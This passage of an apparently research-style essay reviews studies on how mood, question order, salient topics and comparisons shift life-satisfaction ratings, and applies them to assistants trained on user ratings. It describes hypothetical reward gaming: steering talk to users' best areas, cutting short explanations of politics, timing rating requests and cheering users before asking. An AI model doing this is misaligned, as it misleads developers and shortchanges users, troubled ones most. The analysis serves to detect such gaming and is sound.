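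Even reminders of death and illness may do little to change how people rate their lives. In *Laboratory Evidence for Emotional Externalities*, Sgroi, Proto and colleagues (2016) asked 269 students at the University of Warwick how happy they were as soon as they sat down. The students then did mental arithmetic and a short maths test, and filled in a questionnaire that asked about bereavement, parental divorce and serious illness in the family over the past five years. Near the end they rated their life satisfaction. If the reminders had distorted this rating, it should have been more closely related to these events than the first rating was. The researchers found a similar pattern in both. But every student got the same questionnaire, several neutral questions separated the painful ones from the final rating, and the two ratings used different wording and scales, so the experiment could easily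 have missed a moderate effect.

*Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* found that university students gave higher overall life ratings on average when they first rated separate areas of their lives. The overall ratings were also less spread out and, by the researchers' tests, more reliable and more valid. This complicates the idea that context only contaminates an answer. Students who have just reviewed the parts of their lives may give a more considered judgement than those who haven't, so some of the rise could belong to L in the equation. An assistant that helped users review their lives before giving a rating might both raise the rating and make it a better measure. But reviewing only the good parts would also raise the rating, and no one could tell from the rating alone which kind of review the assistant had prompted.

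### Why politics mattered and relationships did not

The Gallup experiment and *Many Labs 2* disagree partly because they measured different things. *Many Labs 2* tested whether a question made two answers more strongly correlated, while Gallup's experiment tested whether questions changed the average rating. Asking about a topic can change the correlation without changing the average, or the reverse. Sample size cannot explain the disagreement, since both studies were large.

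The subject of the earlier question probably matters more. A question can only change a rating by making people consider something they would otherwise have left out, or by making them give it more weight. Most people already take their relationship into account when they judge their life, so a question about it adds little. Hardly anyone would think of Congress, so a political question can change the answer more. Counterintuitively, a topic that people feel strongly about but would not normally consider may therefore affect ratings more than an obviously relevant one.

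Strength of feeling would also help explain why Gallup's effect was so large. Only a quarter of Americans approved of Congress in 2009 and 2010, and Deaton concludes that people dislike politics and politicians so much that just thinking about them makes their own lives look worse. By contrast, ticking a box about a relative's illness from four years ago may bring back less feeling than one would expect. Sgroi and colleagues suggest that experiments in which people write about events in their lives produce larger effects because describing an event is more absorbing than answering yes or no.

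The distance between the earlier questions and the rating also matters. Gallup's ladder question came immediately after the political questions, while the standard-of-living question came much later and showed a weaker effect. In the Warwick experiment and in long household interviews, other matters could come in between. None of the studies varied strength of feeling, relevance and distance separately, so we can only guess how much each contributes. But a rating is most likely to be affected when a subject that people feel strongly about, but would not normally consider when rating their lives, comes up just before it.

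### A conversation as a set of earlier questions

A chat that ends with a life-satisfaction rating works like a long questionnaire with that item last. It differs from Gallup's questionnaire in that the assistant strongly influences which questions are asked, can tailor them to each user, and sees each answer before choosing the next question.

With one fixed topic, as in the dating study, kD averages zero, but an assistant that can choose the topic could raise the average rating. Suppose it knows how a user's work, health and family are going, and brings up whichever is going best. If the three are unrelated, the best will on average be about 0.85 SD above the mean, so the average rating rises by 0.85k. The 470 people in *Many Labs 2* who did the relationship task first showed no effect, but given the margin of error, k could be as high as about 0.2 points. The gain could then be as much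 as 0.17 points, more than three times the 0.05 in the earlier comparison of two policies. It could equally be zero, as the full sample suggests. Focusing on one area may also make it seem more important than it is, an error known as the focusing illusion, which would increase k.

The Gallup result suggests an easier way to raise ratings: avoid certain subjects. Suppose a user asks for help understanding an election, and the rating box appears when they have finished. If talking about politics lowers the rating by even half of the 0.6 points that Gallup's questions did, a policy that keeps such answers short, or moves on to the user's weekend plans, will get more reward than one that explains the election properly. The user would learn less, but a reviewer checking only for flattery or false statements would find neither.

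Contrast makes it harder to predict whether a conversation will raise or lower a rating. If users think the assistant is asking for the rating, they may leave out whatever they have just discussed with it, as people did when an introduction tied the two questions together. Dwelling on a user's worst problem could then raise the rating, because the user would judge the rest of their life. If the request seems to come from someone else, the same conversation might lower the rating. Training would favour whichever approach raised ratings, even if the designer could not have predicted which one would.

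## Do salient topics and comparisons change how people rate their lives?

A conversation with an assistant often stays on one subject for a while, such as a move to another city or a row with a sister. That subject may then look more important than it is, an effect that the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman named the focusing illusion. A subject can also affect a rating by giving people a comparison standard, which is something to measure their life against, such as a richer neighbour or their own better days.

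### California and money

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5. Others guessed how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, by about 0.6 points. Yet the Californians who rated their own lives were no more satisfied than the Midwesterners, with a gap of 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences. The groups were large enough to detect a gap of 0.6 points.

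The students were right about the weather. Californians rated their climate 2.35 points higher than Midwesterners rated theirs, and their winters 4 points higher. But the students overestimated how much this would matter. Those who pictured life in the other region also rated climate as more important to wellbeing than those who pictured another university in their own region. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." Someone imagining California thinks of sunshine, while someone living there has exams and a flatmate to think about.

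Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, found that people make the same error about money. They asked working women in Texas how much of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and how much of the day they thought people in various circumstances typically spent in one.

| Circumstances compared | Predicted time in a bad mood | Actual time in a bad mood |
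|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 / over $100,000 | 58% / 26% | 32% / 20% |
| No health insurance / excellent benefits | 50% / 19% | 27% / 22% |
| Close supervision at work / none | 64% / 22% | 37% / 19% |
| Women over 40, alone / married | 41% / 28% | 21% / 23% |

Poorer women spent more of the day in a bad mood than richer women, but the difference was 12 percentage points, not the 32 that people had predicted. The actual figures for income are rough because they come from only 64 poorer and 59 richer women. Still, people overestimated the effect of all four circumstances.

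### Does the illusion affect ratings of one's own life?

In both studies, participants misjudged other people's lives or imagined lives, as the answers from people living those lives showed. The California study gives some reason to expect a smaller effect when an assistant asks users to rate their own present lives. The researchers told half the students that the survey was about climate and wellbeing, which should have made them think about the weather. Schkade and Kahneman report that this did not lead students to consider climate when they rated their own lives. However, one sentence of introduction is a weak prompt compared with twenty minutes of talk about a single subject.

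Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the focusing illusion also affects people's ratings of their own lives, because a question about life as a whole reminds them of their status. Among 745 women in Ohio, household income had a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction but only 0.06 with average happiness over the previous day. The daily measure was about as stable as life satisfaction over two weeks, so random error probably does not explain the gap. The correlations fit the focusing illusion, but they do not show that anyone made an error, because a woman who gives weight to her income may care about security or achievement, and neither has to affect how she feels during the day.

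In *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, Robinson and Klein (2018) argue instead that people already know roughly how satisfied they are and are hard to sway. In one study they describe, people listed what they had thought about while rating their lives. A third mentioned family, 26% friends and 12% health, while fewer mentioned money or comparisons with others. People also tended to have thought about the things they rated as important, with a correlation of 0.67. The focusing illusion would produce the same correlation, though, since people overrate the importance of whatever they have just been thinking about. The bigger experiments on question order are better evidence against large effects, because they mostly failed to repeat results like that of the dating study.

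*Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (O'Donnell, Wilson et al., 2020) did find a large effect. Surprisingly, asking patients about the pandemic raised their life-satisfaction ratings by about 1 point on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.5). The researchers phoned 200 kidney transplant patients in Birmingham, England, who were isolating at home because of their high risk. Before the ratings, the interviewer asked 114 of them, chosen at random, "By the way, how's the COVID-19 pandemic making you feel at the moment?" These patients also wanted to change their lives less than those who weren't asked.

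O'Donnell and colleagues think the question led patients to blame the pandemic for their low mood and so to disregard that mood, as people did in the rainy-day phone calls of 1983. This is hard to accept because the gap is so large, about 0.56 SD. If a mood change of 1 SD shifts ratings by 0.15 SD, as the larger mood experiments suggest, the patients would have needed to be almost 4 SD below their usual mood for disregarding it to raise ratings that much. The question also made patients report feeling happier at that moment, whereas mentioning the weather in 1983 had left mood unchanged. Perhaps they liked being asked, or took the later questions to be about the rest of their lives. Chance may also have enlarged the effect, and the interviewer knew who had heard the question. Still, a question about a frightening subject raised ratings here, while Gallup's questions about politics lowered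 them, so the pleasantness of a subject is a poor guide to its effect on ratings.

### Recent and distant events

The same memory can raise or lower a rating depending on how a person uses it. In Schwarz and Strack's model, a good event makes life look better if it seems to belong to the present, but worse if it seems to belong to another period, because the person then uses it as a standard of comparison.

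The main evidence comes from three experiments that Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger published in 1985 as *Happiness and reminiscing*. In the first, 51 students at a school for translators wrote down three very good or three very bad events, either recent or from at least five years earlier, and then rated their wellbeing. In the third, the researchers asked 64 students to describe either how or why a good or bad past event had happened. In a related unpublished experiment, Schwarz and Hippler asked first-year university students for an event from two years earlier, and reminded some of them that this was before they came to university.

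The table gives the average ratings, all converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| What people wrote about | After good events | After bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Events at least five years old | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| An event two years ago | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| An event two years ago, "before you came to the university" | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| How a past event happened | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Why a past event happened | 6.8 | 7.9 |

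People rated their lives higher after recalling recent good events than after recalling recent bad ones, and the pattern reversed for distant events. A few words about starting university were enough to make people see a memory as part of a finished period of their lives rather than part of the present. Describing how an event happened worked like the vivid accounts in the second 1985 experiment because it brought back the old feeling.

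These results are much less certain than the neat pattern suggests. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the reversal for distant events in the first experiment was not statistically significant on its own. Each group had only about 13 people, and no group wrote about neutral events, so we can't tell whether the distant good events lowered ratings or the distant bad ones raised them. The second experiment is better evidence that a distant good event can lower ratings, since the database lists the gap between brief accounts of good and bad past events as significant. But with nine students per group, the estimate is very imprecise.

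The effects are also suspiciously large. Writing down three recent events seems to have moved ratings by 1.8 points, three times as much as Gallup's political questions did. The experiments come from the same period and the same small group of researchers as the early mood studies, and the same doubts apply. Robinson and Klein mention a 1993 experiment by Eiser and de Mey that also varied whether memories were good or bad and whether they were vivid. Its results were complicated and did not seem to follow the expected pattern.

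A later study supports one part of the explanation. In *Engaging in an experiential processing mode increases positive emotional response during recall*, people felt more positive emotion when they concentrated on the sensory experience of a pleasant memory. The study measured happiness and sadness, so it does not show that life satisfaction would also increase.

### Other people and imagined lives

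Downward comparison, or comparing oneself with someone worse off, seems an easy way to feel better about one's life. Schwarz and Strack describe a 1990 experiment in which students reported higher wellbeing when a disabled person, who was working with the researchers, was in the room. The effect appeared when students filled in the questionnaire themselves, which is also how people answer a rating box in an app.

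The comfort of comparing oneself with someone worse off depends on believing that the same thing will not happen to oneself. Someone newly diagnosed with HIV may take no comfort from meeting a person with advanced AIDS, whose condition could be their own future. A friend's trouble may also be upsetting. Outside the laboratory, people often avoid contact with those who are worse off, and compare themselves with imaginary people to claim that they are doing better than others.

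A life-satisfaction rating taken right after an upward comparison, one with someone better off, can mislead. In a study of new college students, those who compared themselves with more successful people felt worse at first but had adapted better to college four months later. The students chose their own comparisons, so those who compared upward may have been more ambitious and adapted better anyway. If the comparisons did help them adapt, an assistant rewarded on same-day ratings would learn to discourage them.

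People also compare their lives with lives they might have had. Olympic bronze medallists reported more satisfaction than silver medallists, presumably because bronze medallists can easily imagine winning no medal, while silver medallists can easily imagine winning gold. In the experiments in *It's a Wonderful Life*, students wrote either about how a good event in their life might never have happened or about how it had become part of their life. Those who imagined its absence reported better moods, although people do not expect such thoughts to cheer them up. The experiments measured mood and relationship satisfaction, so it remains unclear whether imagining the absence of good things raises life satisfaction, and for how long.

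### The question brings its own standard

The wording of a questionnaire can supply a comparison even when the conversation has not. In a study described by Schwarz and Strack, researchers asked Germans how much television they watched each day. The answer options ended at "more than two and a half hours" for some people and began at "up to two and a half hours" for others. People assumed that the middle options were typical, and those whose options made them look like heavy viewers reported less satisfaction with their leisure time.

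The Cantril ladder may also draw people's attention to power and money, on a larger scale. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question. After rating their lives, people described in a few words what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words concerned power or money. Removing the ladder image cut this to about 11%, and also removing the words "bottom" and "top" cut it to 7%. When the top stood for "the most harmonious life", the share was about 5%, and people wrote more about family and mental health.

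People also wanted less of what the ladder seemed to represent. When asked which step they would like to be on, they chose 8.4 on average, compared with 8.9 when the researchers removed the ladder image. Fewer than a third wanted the top step, even though the question defines it as the best possible life for them.

Most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, even in the original version. The study is better evidence about what people take the question to mean than about how the wording changes their answers. The ladder ratings tracked people's sense of their social rank more closely (a coefficient of 0.54) than ratings on the same scale without the ladder (0.43), but that difference is within the margin of error. The difference between the ladder ratings and ratings on a happiness scale (0.31) is larger than the margin of error.

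A fixed wording affects all users alike, so it would not by itself favour one version of an assistant over another. But it could affect which conversations raise ratings most. If the ladder makes people think of rank, talking about a promotion may raise ratings more than talking about reconciling with a brother. Nilsson and colleagues expect the plain life-satisfaction question to avoid some of this, though earlier research found that it also makes people think of wealth more than a question about harmony does.

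### One user, three conversations

Suppose a user was promoted last week, won a national swimming title at seventeen, and has a friend who just lost her home. The user's considered judgement of her life, L in the rating equation, is 7. She talks to the assistant about one of these subjects for ten minutes and then rates her life.

| Subject | Likely effect on the rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
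| The promotion | Up | Fair for the direction, but early studies exaggerated the size |
| The swimming title, mentioned in passing | Down | Weak: small experiments and unpublished data |
| The swimming title, relived in detail | Up, through mood | Weak for vivid recall, fair for a small effect of mood |
| The friend's lost home | Up if she feels safe from the same fate, down if the news upsets her | Weak |

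The promotion is the topic most likely to raise her rating, because it is part of her present life and talking about it is likely to please her. Based on the larger mood experiments, a 1 SD improvement in mood would add about 0.2 points. Her swimming title could raise or lower the rating, depending on a detail as small as whether the assistant asks what the final felt like or remarks that those were the days.

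### Gratitude, reframing and a test

An assistant might also suggest that the user write down three things she is grateful for, or help her see a failed interview as practice. Both direct her attention to the better parts of her life just before she rates it, as an assistant trying to game the rating would. Therapists and friends do the same to help. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* argues that helping people refocus on the positive aspects of their lives may raise their usual level of happiness. If so, some of the rise in her rating reflects a rise in L.

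The trials are consistent with both readings. According to *Efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well being*, recent preregistered experiments found that expressing gratitude improved several measures of wellbeing. But in the randomised trial reported in *Positive Psychology and Gratitude Interventions*, life satisfaction rose about as much among people who listed neutral events each day as among people who listed things they were grateful for. Only positive feelings rose more in the gratitude group. The researchers noticed that the neutral group had mostly listed good events, so the two exercises may have been nearly the same. Keeping a daily list, or answering the same questions twice, may also have raised the scores in both groups.

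A practical test is whether the change lasts after the topic has left the person's mind. Immediately after an exercise, the average difference in ratings between users who did it and similar users who did not includes the effects of mood and context, aΔM and bΔC in the earlier equation. Once the mood and the topic fade, both terms return to about zero, leaving ΔL. For example, if a hypothetical exercise raises ratings by 0.4 points immediately and by 0.1 points two weeks later, a quarter of the rise has lasted, and the assistant should not be rewarded for the other 0.3 points. Users have to be randomly assigned to do the exercise or not, because people who choose to do gratitude exercises may differ from those who don't. The later question also has to come without a reminder of the exercise, which is one reason to consider delayed surveys.

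The test can be wrong in both directions. An evening's relief from worry is worth having even if it no longer affects ratings two weeks later, so a rise that fades may still reflect real help. A lasting rise can also come from a false belief, as when an assistant persuades someone that a badly paid job is the best they could ever get.

The hardest case is a user who keeps noticing good things because the exercise has become a habit. Her attention has changed permanently, and so has the way she would rate her life on an ordinary day, so L in the equation has risen. But if she notices them only because the assistant brings them up every evening, the rise depends on the reminders, and a survey taken while they continue would make it look lasting. Pausing the reminders for a randomly chosen group of users, with their consent, would distinguish the two cases.

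## How much of a life-satisfaction rating can change from one occasion to the next?

The experiments on mood, question order and salient topics changed the circumstances in which people were asked and measured the effect on their ratings. Researchers can also ask the same people the same question weeks or years apart, without manipulating the circumstances, and see how well the answers agree. If ratings depended mostly on the mood or topic of the moment, people's answers would vary widely between occasions. On the whole they don't, which is good evidence that these influences are limited in ordinary surveys, but weaker evidence that they are limited when an assistant has been rewarded for raising the ratings.

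### Asking the same people twice

The test-retest correlation measures how well people's first answers predict their second. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. With a correlation of 0.6, people who were 1 standard deviation (SD) above average the first time will be, on average, 0.6 SD above it the second time. If the mean is 7 and the SD is 1.5, those who first answered 8.5 will average 7.9 the second time.

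If each rating is the sum of a stable part and a part that is new each time, the correlation between ratings from two occasions equals the share of the variance (the SD squared) that comes from the stable part. A correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance comes from the stable part and 40% from the part that changes.

Schwarz and Strack wrote in their 1999 chapter that correlations between repeated ratings are usually about 0.40, and do not exceed 0.60 even when an interviewer asks the same question twice within an hour. This fit their view that people form their answer on the spot. If they were right, well over half of the variance in ratings would usually not carry over from one occasion to the next.

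The figure of 0.40 is too low. Schimmack, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Stability and Change of Well Being*, cite several meta-analyses that contradict it. Scales with several items reach correlations above 0.8 over a month, and one analysis of large surveys found a short-term average of about 0.6. They also point out that if two answers from one person correlated at only 0.40, a correlation of 0.40 between identical twins would oddly imply that one twin's answer predicts the other's as well as it predicts that same twin's next answer, and that wellbeing is almost entirely genetic.

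A result in Schwarz and Strack's chapter is also hard to reconcile with their claim. In a 1991 experiment, people rated their happiness in one questionnaire and their life satisfaction in another that seemed to come from a different researcher, and the two ratings correlated at 0.96. When one researcher asked both questions in a row, the correlation fell to 0.75, presumably because people assumed the researcher was asking about two different things. The same assumption could lower the agreement when an interviewer repeats a question within the hour. Memory has the opposite effect, since people may repeat the number they gave before.

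Still, 0.60 is a reasonable guide to the retest correlation for a single question. Schimmack and colleagues had some respondents in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same people, answer its 0-to-10 life-satisfaction question again after six weeks. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.71 among long-standing members of the panel but only 0.55 among people new to the questions.

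A study with a shorter gap, in which Krueger and Schkade surveyed American women twice, two weeks apart, gives a similar figure. *The Association Between Life Satisfaction and Affective Well-Being* (Berlin and Fors, 2017) reports that correcting for unreliability in that study raised the correlation between life satisfaction and the previous day's feelings from 0.31 to 0.50. That correction implies retest correlations of around 0.6.

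### Splitting a rating into four parts

Researchers cannot tell from a single retest why the rest of the variance does not carry over. Someone who answers 8 in March and 6 in April may have lost a friend, slept badly or tapped the wrong number. With at least four rounds of answers, researchers can begin to separate these causes, because different influences fade at different speeds. Some differences between people last indefinitely. Others change slowly, as when a career advances or a marriage deteriorates over several years. Occasion-specific influences affect only one round, and random error affects only one answer.

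Let t be the share of variance that comes from lasting differences and s the share that comes from slow change, and let β be the correlation of the slow part with itself a year later. The correlation between ratings k years apart should then be

r = t + sβᵏ

Schimmack and colleagues estimated that stable and slowly changing influences together account for 63% of the variance in life-satisfaction ratings (99% confidence interval 56% to 70%), split about equally. They also estimated that the slowly changing part has a correlation of 0.89 (0.84 to 0.94) from one year to the next. In their model, the correlation between ratings on two occasions is therefore 0.60 after one year and 0.41 after ten. It continues to fall as the gap grows, but never below the share of variance due to stable influences.

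The predicted correlation for a six-week gap is 0.63, but the panel members' actual correlation was 0.71. Some influence, such as the pleasure of a small lottery win, must therefore have lasted six weeks but faded within a year. Schimmack and colleagues estimate that such influences account for about 10% of the variance, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 16%.

This method counts a good mood on Tuesday as random error, because the mood will not last six weeks, so that 10% does not measure the influence of mood and context. To detect the effect of such a mood, researchers need answers to several questions from the same sitting. If someone answers all of them more favourably than usual, the occasion is probably responsible, because random error would raise some answers and lower others.

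In 2004, Eid and Diener separated the effect of the occasion from random error using students who filled in the Satisfaction With Life Scale three times, four weeks apart. Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan took a similar approach in 2012 with four national panels. They put the average reliability of a single life-satisfaction question at 0.72, according to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*, which leaves 28% of the variance as random error. In their earlier study of two panels, *How stable is happiness* (2007), they could not separate the effect of the occasion from random error.

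| Study | People and timing | Lasting differences | Slow change | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eid and Diener | Students, three times in about two months | 74–83%, including slow change | Not separated | 12–16% |
| *How stable is happiness* | Two national panels, yearly | 34–38% | 29–34% | Not separated from error |
| Lucas and Donnellan, 2012 | Four national panels, over 68,000 people | 26–38% | 24–36% | 5–13% |
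| Schimmack and colleagues | German panel, yearly and after six weeks | About 32% | About 32% | About 10%, counting only what lasts six weeks |

Only the last study's figures come with confidence intervals. The ranges in the other rows show how much the estimates varied within each study.

Diary studies, in which people rate their lives repeatedly over a short period, give similar figures. Willroth and colleagues cite one in which 18% of the variance was from day to day, and another in which 9% was from week to week. Both figures probably include some random error. For a single question, 10% is a reasonable working estimate of the share of variance due to the occasion.

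The same models show that life satisfaction is less stable than personality. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) pooled retest correlations from many long-running studies. Changing influences accounted for 42% to 56% of the reliable variance in life satisfaction, self-esteem and everyday feelings, but only 17% in personality traits. An assistant that really improved people's lives could therefore produce a lasting rise in their ratings.

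### What 10% means in points

The square root of the occasion-specific variance expresses that influence in points on the scale. If ratings have an SD of 2, their variance is 4, and 10% of that is 0.4, so one SD of occasion-specific influence is √0.4, or about 0.63 points. With the SD of 1.5 used earlier for life satisfaction, the same 10% gives 0.47 points, and the table's range of 5% to 16% gives 0.34 to 0.6 points. The circumstances of the day therefore move a life-satisfaction rating by roughly half a point or less on about two occasions in three.

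Half a point is a meaningful change compared with the effects of major life events. Deaton's comparison between the Gallup effect and job loss implies that becoming unemployed lowers a ladder rating by about 0.8 points. An ordinary good or bad day can therefore move a rating 60% to 80% as much as losing a job does. The difference between recently married and recently widowed people was about 1.5 points, or two to three times one SD of occasion-specific influence.

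Life events can affect ratings for far longer than passing moods do. According to the studies that Robinson and Klein review, people adapt to marriage or widowhood within about three years, while unemployment and disability can lower life satisfaction for much longer. The effect of a good day has usually gone by the next survey. Long-term changes can also be much larger. Fujita and Diener compared Germans' average ratings over the first and last five years of a 17-year period, and for almost 9% of people the two averages differed by 3 points or more on a 10-point scale. But a developer who collects only one rating per user cannot tell whether half a point came from a new job or a pleasant afternoon.

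The stability studies also provide a check on the mood experiments. If mood shifts a rating by *a* points per SD of mood, and people's moods naturally vary by about as much as the experiments changed them, mood contributes a² to the variance of ratings. If *a* is 0.2 points, that is 0.04 out of a total variance of 2.25, or just under 2%. At 0.45 points, the top of the earlier range, it is 9%, which is nearly all of the variance specific to the occasion. The effects of 1 SD or more in the early experiments are inconsistent with the stability studies, because everyday moods would then account for all of the variance and no differences in ratings would carry over from one year to the next.

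The strongest reason for reassurance is that most of a rating comes from things an assistant cannot change in twenty minutes, and only a small part depends on the occasion. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* likewise found that the topics of an interview had little effect on the final rating. But retest correlations and shares of variance describe differences between people, while a reward depends on the level of the ratings.

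### Adding a point to everyone's rating

Suppose five users rate their lives 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in March. In April, an assistant says something pleasant to each of them just before the question, and they answer 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The average has risen by one point, but the test-retest correlation is a perfect 1 and the variance is unchanged, so a statistical model would estimate no occasion-specific influence.

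Adding any constant c to every rating on one occasion leaves the correlation between occasions unchanged. A correlation compares each person's distance from the average on the two occasions, and the average also moves by c, so the distances stay the same. (On a real scale, people who already answer 10 cannot go higher, which weakens the correlation slightly.) Real influences don't affect everyone equally. If a conversation raises ratings by m points on average, and its effect varies between people with an SD of v, then m adds nothing to the variance and v adds about v². A high correlation between occasions therefore limits how large v can be, but it doesn't limit m.

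For the same reason, Schwarz and Strack worried less about chance events than about question order, which affects almost everyone in a survey and so biases the average. An assistant that talks to every user before the rating is much more like question order than like a chance event.

### Ordinary days and a trained assistant

The 10% figure reflects conditions on the days when people happened to answer a survey. It depends on both how strongly an influence affects ratings and how much that influence varied during the study. An influence that hardly varied would add little to the figure, even if a large change in it could still change ratings a lot.

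Gallup's political questions are a similar case. Most surveys don't include questions about Congress just before the one about life as a whole, so the usual estimates of occasion-specific variance leave out their effect. When Gallup included them, the average rating fell by 0.6 points, which no retest study without such questions could have predicted.

The assistant would also try many ways of talking to people during training, which would reinforce those followed by higher ratings. Choosing when to ask could have a sizeable effect even if every day were ordinary. The best of ten randomly chosen occasions is, on average, about 1.5 SD better than usual. One SD is 0.47 points, so an assistant that always recognised the best of the ten and asked for the rating then would gain about 0.7 points. No assistant could do this perfectly, but if its guesses correlated at only 0.3 with the true influence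 of each occasion, it would still gain about 0.2 points, as much as the mood experiments suggest for improving everyone's mood by a full SD.

An assistant could also create conditions that people rarely experience before a survey, such as a conversation with someone who remembers everything they have done well and is always willing to hear about it, so the natural variance in ratings does not limit how much an assistant could change them. The interviews in the stability studies covered topics that researchers had chosen for other reasons, and nobody had adjusted them over thousands of attempts to raise the final answer. How much such adjustment could raise ratings is unknown, and it may reach a limit quickly.

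### Small shares of variance and large averages

The share of variance is also a poor guide to how much something matters across many people. With an SD of 1.5 to 2 points, Gallup's 0.6-point drop, which affected half the sample, accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variance. If 5% of people are unemployed and each loses 0.8 points as a result, unemployment explains only about 1% of the variance, though most people would consider losing a job important.

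Robinson and Klein report that the circumstances surveys usually record, such as age, income and marital status, together explain less than 10% of the variance in early work and about 15% in later work. The occasion of asking, at 10%, accounts for about as much. If that share is too small to matter, the same reasoning casts doubt on whether an assistant could do much good by improving people's circumstances.

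In the earlier example, one policy gained 0.05 points per conversation through mood. Across users of both policies, this difference would explain an even smaller share of the variance, about 0.03%. No retest study would detect it, but training could still reward it.

### What the stability of ratings does limit

According to the retest studies, a single occasion is unlikely to change most people's ratings by much. With an SD of 0.47 points, the effect of an ordinary occasion exceeds 1 point in either direction only about one time in thirty, and almost never reaches 2 points. A developer who found that a single friendly conversation had raised average life satisfaction by 2 points should suspect a mistake, such as unhappy users skipping the question. A change of a few tenths of a point would be unremarkable, but it would be enough for training to favour one policy over another.

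Willroth and colleagues had 536 women in three groups rate their lives and emotions for two weeks, either daily or several times a day. The women differed a good deal in how much their life ratings changed. Ratings tended to change more in women whose ratings followed their emotions more closely, and in those with worse psychological health or higher neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. Troubled users, whom a misleading rating could harm most, may therefore have the ratings that are easiest to raise.

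The limit on how much temporary influences can change ratings also assumes that these influences are present on some occasions and absent on others. An assistant that cheers up the same user before every rating is a constant condition of measurement, like the fixed order of questions in an annual survey. If it consistently cheers up some users more than others, a statistical model would treat the resulting difference in ratings as a lasting difference between those people. The ratings would look more stable, and a developer who judged their quality by the test-retest correlation would conclude that they had improved.

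## Do conversations with chatbots change people's mood?

If mood affects life ratings as weakly as the larger experiments suggest, an assistant would have to raise a user's mood by about a quarter of an SD to gain the 0.05 points in the earlier comparison of two policies. Recent studies suggest that a chatbot can raise mood this much within minutes, at least compared with leaving someone to deal with a painful subject alone. They found much less change that lasted for weeks.

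### Chatting and journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of an immediate effect. In the study, 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics, spending about a minute on each. After every conversation or entry, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The topics ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. The researchers used a hidden prompt to instruct the chatbot to be empathic and therapeutic and to put users' emotional wellbeing first.

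People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest on the most negative topics. The researchers' regression, which adjusts for age, sex, education and symptoms of depression, implies an average gap of about 9 points. The gap was close to zero for gratitude and about 18 points for hurt feelings. For a woman who is average on the other measures, the regression predicts a happiness score of 42 after writing about hurt feelings and 60 after chatting about them.

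This does not mean that the chatbot raised anyone's happiness by 18 points. Nobody rated their happiness just before a conversation, and writing about an old injury probably makes people feel worse, so the chat may only have brought them back to how they felt before. The journal writers also gave their rating about a minute after starting on the topic, while the chatters had around five minutes for the bad feeling to fade.

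The chatters were also older than the journal writers (45 on average, against 37), and a smaller share were women (43%, against 62%). Heffner and colleagues do not describe assigning people to the two groups at random. But the chatters' opening messages, written before the chatbot had replied, matched the journal entries in length and tone on every topic, which makes it more likely that the conversation caused much of the gap. The study ended the same day, so it does not show how long the gap lasted.

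The missing "before" rating matters less for training than it seems to, because training compares one way of replying with another. If one policy leaves users dwelling on an injury and another steers them away from it, the difference in mood at the end could resemble the difference between journaling and chatting, even if neither policy makes anyone happier than they were before the conversation.

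### How the chatbot's tone spread to the user

Heffner and colleagues used separate copies of GPT-4 to score the sentiment of what people and the chatbot wrote, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was nearly always more positive. On the fitted line, user messages that scored 2 got replies that scored about 5, and messages that scored 8 got replies that scored about 8.6.

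Users' tone then moved towards the chatbot's. The tone of the chatbot's last message predicted the tone of the user's next message better than the user's own previous message did (coefficients of 0.35 and 0.21). With each exchange, users' tone rose by about 0.9 points on negative topics and fell by about 0.4 on positive ones. The chatbot's influence was stronger on negative topics, where its previous message accounted for 69% of the explained variation in the user's tone, compared with 46% on positive ones.

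To connect tone with happiness, the researchers borrowed an idea from experiments on gambling, in which people's happiness depends less on what they win than on whether they win more than they expected. They treated the tone of a message as the winnings. A sentiment prediction error is the difference between the tone of a user's message and the tone expected. For the first message, the expected tone is neutral, or 5. For every later message, it is the tone of that user's first message. The model is

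H = H₀ + 2.20E₁ + 0.55E₂ + 0.97E₃

where H is happiness after the chat, H₀ is a baseline, E₁ is the error for the first message, E₂ is the average error for the messages in the middle, and E₃ is the error for the last message.

Suppose a user opens a conversation about depression at 2, averages 5 in the middle and ends at 7. The errors are −3, +3 and +5, so the model adds −6.6, +1.65 and +4.85 points. These sum to about zero, so the model predicts that the user ends up roughly as happy as after a neutral chat. For someone who writes the same first message in a journal and stops there, only the first error counts, and the model predicts happiness 6.6 points below that level. The model reproduces the main finding, that chatting helps most on topics where people start low. Although the researchers fitted it only to the chats, its predictions of the journal writers' average happiness correlated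 at 0.47 with their reports.

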